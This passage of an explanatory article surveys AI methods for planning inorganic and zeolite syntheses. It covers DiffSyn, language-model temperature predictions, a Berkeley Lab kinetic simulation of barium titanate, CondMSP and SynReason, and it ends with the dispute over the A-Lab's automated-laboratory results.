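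The team also had the models predict two temperatures, one for calcination and one for sintering. In solid-state synthesis, calcination is the first heating step, in which the powders react (zeolite chemists use the word for burning out the template). Sintering is a later, usually hotter step that fuses the powder into a dense solid. The best single models were off by an average of about 126 °C for calcination and 101 °C for sintering.

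Part of that error may be unavoidable given the information in the recipes. Prein and colleagues cite an experiment in which milling the powders for an extra hour lowered the calcination temperature of barium titanate (BaTiO₃), a material common in electronics, by more than 100 °C. A model can't account for this effect without data on milling time.

Language models can also miss the variety of recipes that DiffSyn was designed to capture. The team collected 24 published recipes for barium titanate and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for 24 more. Gemini's answers clustered narrowly around one typical recipe. Eight answers from each of three models matched the spread of the published recipes better and included a second cluster of lower calcination temperatures. The test covered only one material, and the models' answers may have differed for reasons unrelated to chemistry, but mixing models is an easy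 way to get more varied suggestions.

Prein and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to write 28,548 solid-state recipes. They trained a smaller specialized model, SyntMTE, first on these and then on published recipes. Its average errors were 73 °C for sintering temperatures and 98 °C for calcination temperatures. Without the artificial recipes, the errors were 75 °C and 103 °C, so those recipes don't explain most of SyntMTE's advantage over the language models.

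The team acknowledges that all the language models may have read some of the test recipes during training. One response is to let the model look up recipes openly. *Interpretable physics-informed retrieval-augmented generation language model* (2026) describes a system that searches a collection of 13,820 crystals that chemists have made. It chose the right synthesis method for 91.4% of materials, compared with 72.1% for the language model alone. Adding new recipes to the collection improves the system without retraining. But choosing a method is much easier than writing a full recipe, and a search can turn up bad information.

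### What does the language model go by?

Comparing a language model's answers with published recipes can't show whether it understands a synthesis or has memorised it. Van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, tested this with new experiments at the Paris company Altrove. They tried to make each of eight oxides with the same 30 heating programmes, 240 syntheses in all, and measured how much of each product was the target. Three of the oxides had no previously reported synthesis, so a model couldn't have memorised their recipes.

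The researchers then showed GPT-5.6 Sol two recipes for the same oxide at a time and asked which would give the purer product. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they hid the target and the precursors, so that the model saw only how the powders were processed, it was still right 68% of the time. When they instead hid the temperatures, its accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points. Given two recipes with different peak temperatures, the model chose the hotter one 72% of the time.

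So GPT-5.6 Sol relied mostly on the rule that higher temperatures are better, which is often true for these materials. The exception was an oxide that formed only at low temperatures. For that oxide, the model was right 62% of the time when it was given the chemistry and about 25% of the time when it wasn't, so its chemical knowledge helped it override the rule. On another new oxide, it did slightly worse than guessing even with all the information.

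Accuracy averaged 78% on known materials and 62% on new ones. One would expect this gap if the model partly relied on memory, but seven materials are too few to be sure (the team left the eighth out of this comparison because its status was unclear). Van Tilborg and colleagues also kept the precursors the same for each oxide, so their experiment provides little evidence of how well a language model chooses them. It is still a harder test than DiffSyn has had, because it includes measured failures and materials that aren't in the literature.

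### Simulating the reaction

Researchers can use physics to plan a synthesis without published recipes. Many calculations compare the energies of the possible products and predict that the most stable one will form. According to van Tilborg and colleagues, this prediction is reliable only if the target's energy is lower than that of every competing product by at least 60 millielectronvolts per atom, which is true of about 15% of the reactions that researchers have listed. In other cases, the product that forms may be the one whose atoms can get into place fastest.

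On 3 August, Berkeley Lab (2026), a US national laboratory in California, announced a simulation that includes this movement of atoms. Karan, Gallant and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Ion correlations explain kinetic selectivity in diffusion-limited solid-state synthesis reactions*. They assume that a thin, disordered, liquid-like layer forms where two grains of powder touch. The atoms have to cross this layer before a new crystal can grow.

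The team used machine learning to imitate expensive quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces between atoms, then simulated how ions move through such layers. This equation gives the flow of each type of ion:

Jᵢ = −Σⱼ Lᵢⱼ ∇μⱼ

Here Jᵢ is the flow of ion i, ∇μⱼ is the gradient that pushes ion j, and Lᵢⱼ measures how much a push on ion j moves ion i. The sum covers every type of ion because ions drag on or repel one another. In layers rich in barium, for example, the barium ions hinder each other's movement.

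The last stage simulates the reaction on a three-dimensional grid of cells, each filled with one compound. At every step, neighbouring cells may react, at a rate that depends on the energy released, the temperature and how fast ions move through the product. As the simulated furnace heats up, the grid shows which compounds appear and disappear. Berkeley Lab reports that a run takes minutes.

Karan and colleagues checked the simulation against published experiments on four mixtures of barium oxide and titanium dioxide, a difficult system because many of its possible products are almost equally stable. For a one-to-one mixture heated to about 1,230 °C, the simulation produced almost pure barium titanate, as the experiments had. When the team left out the movement of ions, barium titanate made up only about 70% of the simulated product.

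With five parts of titanium dioxide to one of barium oxide, however, the simulation ended with Ba₂Ti₉O₂₀, a compound that the chemists hadn't found in the real product. Karan and colleagues suggest that the chemists stopped heating earlier, which is possible, since the original article doesn't give the heating times. In the Berkeley Lab announcement, senior author Kristin Persson says that the model got "the full sequence of events" right, which slightly overstates the result for this mixture.

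The model's main weakness is that the part predicting how ions move covers only barium, titanium and oxygen. Its training data included 4,628 atomic structures, and another family of materials would need its own calculations. Berkeley Lab plans a general version. A chemist also has to supply the precursors and the heating programme, so the simulation checks recipes rather than proposing them.

It could therefore work well with a model that does. Staley, Arbaugh and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Language Models with Physics-based Simulation for Synthesis of Inorganic Materials*, tried a simpler version of this with niobium oxides, using language models to propose routes and a simplified simulation to evaluate them. The language models found more viable routes than standard search algorithms, although the researchers included those algorithms mainly to show how hard the problem is. The whole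 test took place on a computer.

Zeolites would be difficult to simulate this way. They grow from a water-based gel rather than between grains of powder, and both the template and the water affect the result. They are also metastable, so a simulation that leads to the most stable product could easily produce a dense crystal such as quartz instead.

### How could DiffSyn handle discrete choices?

DiffSyn has a small version of the same problem, because it can't predict which silica source to use or whether to add seed crystals. The DiffSyn paper suggests discrete diffusion, autoregressive models and reinforcement learning as possible solutions, but doesn't explain how they would work.

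One common version of discrete diffusion blanks out the choices in a recipe instead of adding random numbers to them. At every step, each remaining choice has a small chance of being blanked out, until none are left. The network learns to fill in the blanks, given the target and whatever is still visible. To write a new recipe, it starts with only blanks and fills in a few at a time. If it fills in lithium carbonate first, it can use that when filling in the cobalt source, which avoids the mismatched pairs that come from treating precursors as independent. DiffSyn's ordinary process could handle the gel amounts and temperatures at the same time.

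An autoregressive model makes its choices one after another, as a language model writes one word after another. The probability of choosing A and then B is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A:

p(A, then B) = p(A) × p(B | A)

A set of precursors has no natural order, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of every order in which the model could list them. If the model gives "lithium carbonate, then Co₃O₄" a probability of 0.30 and the reverse order 0.15, the probability of the pair is 0.45.

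The evidence for this approach is mixed. Prein and colleagues tried a version of Retro-Rank-In that picked precursors one at a time, and its first guess was right only 18.7% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the normal version on the same test. They attribute this partly to too little data to learn which precursors go together. Language models also generate their answers one word at a time and do much better, probably because they learned from far more text. A small autoregressive model trained only on zeolite recipes could also have too little data.

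In reinforcement learning, a model proposes recipes, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat the good ones. *SynReason*, a 2026 workshop paper by Pan, Prein and others, applies this to language models that recommend precursors. The model gives several answers to the same question, and each gets a reward based on how well it agrees with experimental data. Training compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the good answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each of the others about −0.6. Training then makes the good answer more likely, while a penalty limits how much the model's behaviour changes from the original.

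Reinforcement learning needs only a score, so it can handle any kind of choice, and the score could include cost or yield. But it tends to concentrate on the highest-scoring answers, which could undo the variety DiffSyn is meant to provide. If the rewards come from published recipes, it also penalizes good recipes that no one has tried.

There may be a simpler solution for zeolites. DiffSyn already takes one discrete choice, the template, as an input. The team could add the silica source as another input, since the ZeoSyn dataset records it, and chemists could then compare recipes for each source they have. This wouldn't require a new type of model, but it would split the roughly ten recipes per zeolite–template system into even smaller groups.

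### From a recipe to a plan

Pan has since worked on a broader planner for solid-state synthesis. *CondMSP* (Noh, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects precursors, predicts the temperature, time and atmosphere, and then uses those conditions to help select the sequence of operations, such as mixing, heating and annealing. It also selects which recipes to try when a laboratory's furnace time is limited.

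Each recipe's score is the model's confidence in the precursors divided by the rank of the sequence of operations. Suppose the confidence is 0.6 for one set of precursors and 0.3 for another. The best three sequences for the first set score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the best for the second scores 0.3. A chemist with time for three attempts would try two recipes from the first set and one from the second, rather than three from the first. The system also looks for recipes that can share a furnace. In the team's simulations, a furnace holds eight samples, all of which must need the same temperature, time and atmosphere.

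With 30 attempts per material, CondMSP's selection included the published recipe 40.0% of the time, compared with 34.7% for the strongest competing system. With three furnace runs, the figures were 32.9% and 27.9%. A match required the same precursors and the same operations in the same order as the published recipe, but not the same temperature. Noh and colleagues say this measures agreement with the literature, not success in a laboratory.

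CondMSP does best on procedures that chemists use often. Given the published precursors, it included the right sequence of operations in its top 30 suggestions 96% of the time when that sequence was common in the training data, but only 2% of the time when it was rare. Rare sequences accounted for 28% of the test materials.

The system also predicts one temperature and one time for each set of precursors, the approach DiffSyn was meant to replace. Its predicted temperatures were off by an average of 132 °C. SyntMTE's error was 172 °C here, compared with 73 °C for sintering in its own paper. The two papers divide the data differently and don't predict quite the same temperature, so errors from different papers are a poor guide to which model is better.

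Noh et al. and van Tilborg et al. both cite DiffSyn for the point that one material can have many recipes. Neither group compares DiffSyn with its own system in its main results, and a direct comparison would be awkward because DiffSyn needs a zeolite framework and a template as inputs.

Olanrewaju and colleagues' model for the zeolite EMT could complement DiffSyn because it was trained on failed syntheses as well as successful ones. A chemist could generate template-free recipes for EMT with DiffSyn, then use the EMT model to discard those likely to fail. Testing the remaining recipes and some of the discarded ones would show whether the failed syntheses provided information missing from DiffSyn's training data.

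### Porous frameworks and dense solids

In Winn's article for MIT, the DiffSyn researchers say the approach could next be extended to metal–organic frameworks and inorganic solids. In their paper, they present this extension only as a hypothesis and consider it most likely to work where data are plentiful.

Metal–organic frameworks (MOFs) are the closer match. They are porous crystals in which organic molecules called linkers connect metal ions, and chemists often make them by heating a solution in a closed vessel. DiffSyn's inputs, a description of the pores and an organic molecule, would carry over fairly naturally, with the linker replacing the template. The recipe would need a few new discrete choices, above all the solvent and the metal salt.

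Recent AI work on MOFs has often focused on which ones to make. Shaffer's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* describes a project at Washington University in St. Louis in which Zhiling Zheng's team trained language models on about 4,000 changes to MOF linkers. Using simulations, the AI system found 10 candidates that should harvest water better than the best aluminium-based materials. Zheng says most chemists are more interested in making materials than in predicting them, and proposes training AI systems on written synthesis instructions. The project shows that the MOF literature can supply training data for design, but it doesn't test a way to plan syntheses.

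Dense inorganic solids would require more changes. DiffSyn describes its target mainly by the size and shape of its pores, and a dense ceramic has no pores. A new version would need to describe the target by its composition, as Retro-Rank-In does, and drop most of the ten numbers that describe the gel. Only the general method of guided diffusion would remain from DiffSyn.

That method needs to learn from several recipes for each material, or at least for similar materials. In Noh and colleagues' new test set of 2,344 solid-state materials, only 108 had more than one distinct recipe. The test materials are probably less studied than average, because the team excluded any that appeared in its older data. Even so, if a material has only one published recipe, no one can check whether a model has found the full range.

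The records are also incomplete. Of the 27,110 that Noh and colleagues used to train their predictor of conditions, only 42% gave temperature, time and atmosphere. DiffSyn proposes all twelve numbers in a recipe together, so the team would have to drop incomplete records or fill in the missing values. Recipes written by a language model have no gaps, but they draw on the same literature and improved SyntMTE only slightly. People checked ZeoSyn by hand, and building a comparable collection for another family of materials could take as much work as building the model.

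### Learning from failed runs

An automated laboratory could produce better data by recording every attempt, including failures, in the same way. Winn's article describes such a laboratory as the eventual goal for DiffSyn, with AI systems that propose recipes, have robots test them and use the results to decide what to try next.

The best-known example for inorganic solids is the A-Lab at Berkeley. Robots there mix and heat powders, and software identifies the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns. When a recipe fails, a planning algorithm chooses different precursors based on which compounds formed instead. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in Nature that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days.

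Leeman and colleagues disputed this result in 2024 after re-examining the products. They found repeated errors in how the A-Lab had identified them and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. One objection was that many products were probably known, disordered compounds, in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, rather than the new, ordered compounds the software had reported. Van Tilborg and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their eight oxides, which has a known disordered form and an unknown ordered one. They couldn't reliably tell the two apart by X-ray diffraction, so they left the oxide out of their comparison of known and new materials. A specialist checked all their measurements.

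Such mistakes matter more in an automated laboratory, because the software learns from its own results. If it records a failed synthesis as a success, the planner will suggest similar recipes. Zeolites carry some of the same risk, because X-ray diffraction can miss details of a sample.

More recent systems use language models to do the planning. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) describes SynAgent, which keeps a written hypothesis about how a material forms. It proposes each experiment to test part of that hypothesis, makes and measures the sample, and revises the hypothesis if the result contradicts it. The researchers intend this partly to counter language models' tendency to stay with their initial answer.

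Van Tilborg and colleagues' results suggest that feedback only partly helps with this. They replayed their experiments as if a laboratory were choosing three recipes at a time, and scored how well GPT-5.6 Sol ordered the recipes. A score of 1 means it put the best ones first, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Showing the model earlier results raised its score from 0.74 to 0.78, but it still preferred high temperatures.

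A simple statistical model with no knowledge of chemistry did no better than chance in the first round, when it had no results to learn from. By the second round, after three measurements, it ranked the remaining recipes about as well as the language model did without feedback. Starting with knowledge from the literature was an advantage for about two rounds.

DiffSyn's knowledge also comes from the literature, so its advantage might fade in the same way once a laboratory had its own results. For zeolites, though, avoiding two rounds could still save a lot of time. When a synthesis spends one or two weeks in the oven, two rounds would take even a robot two weeks to a month.
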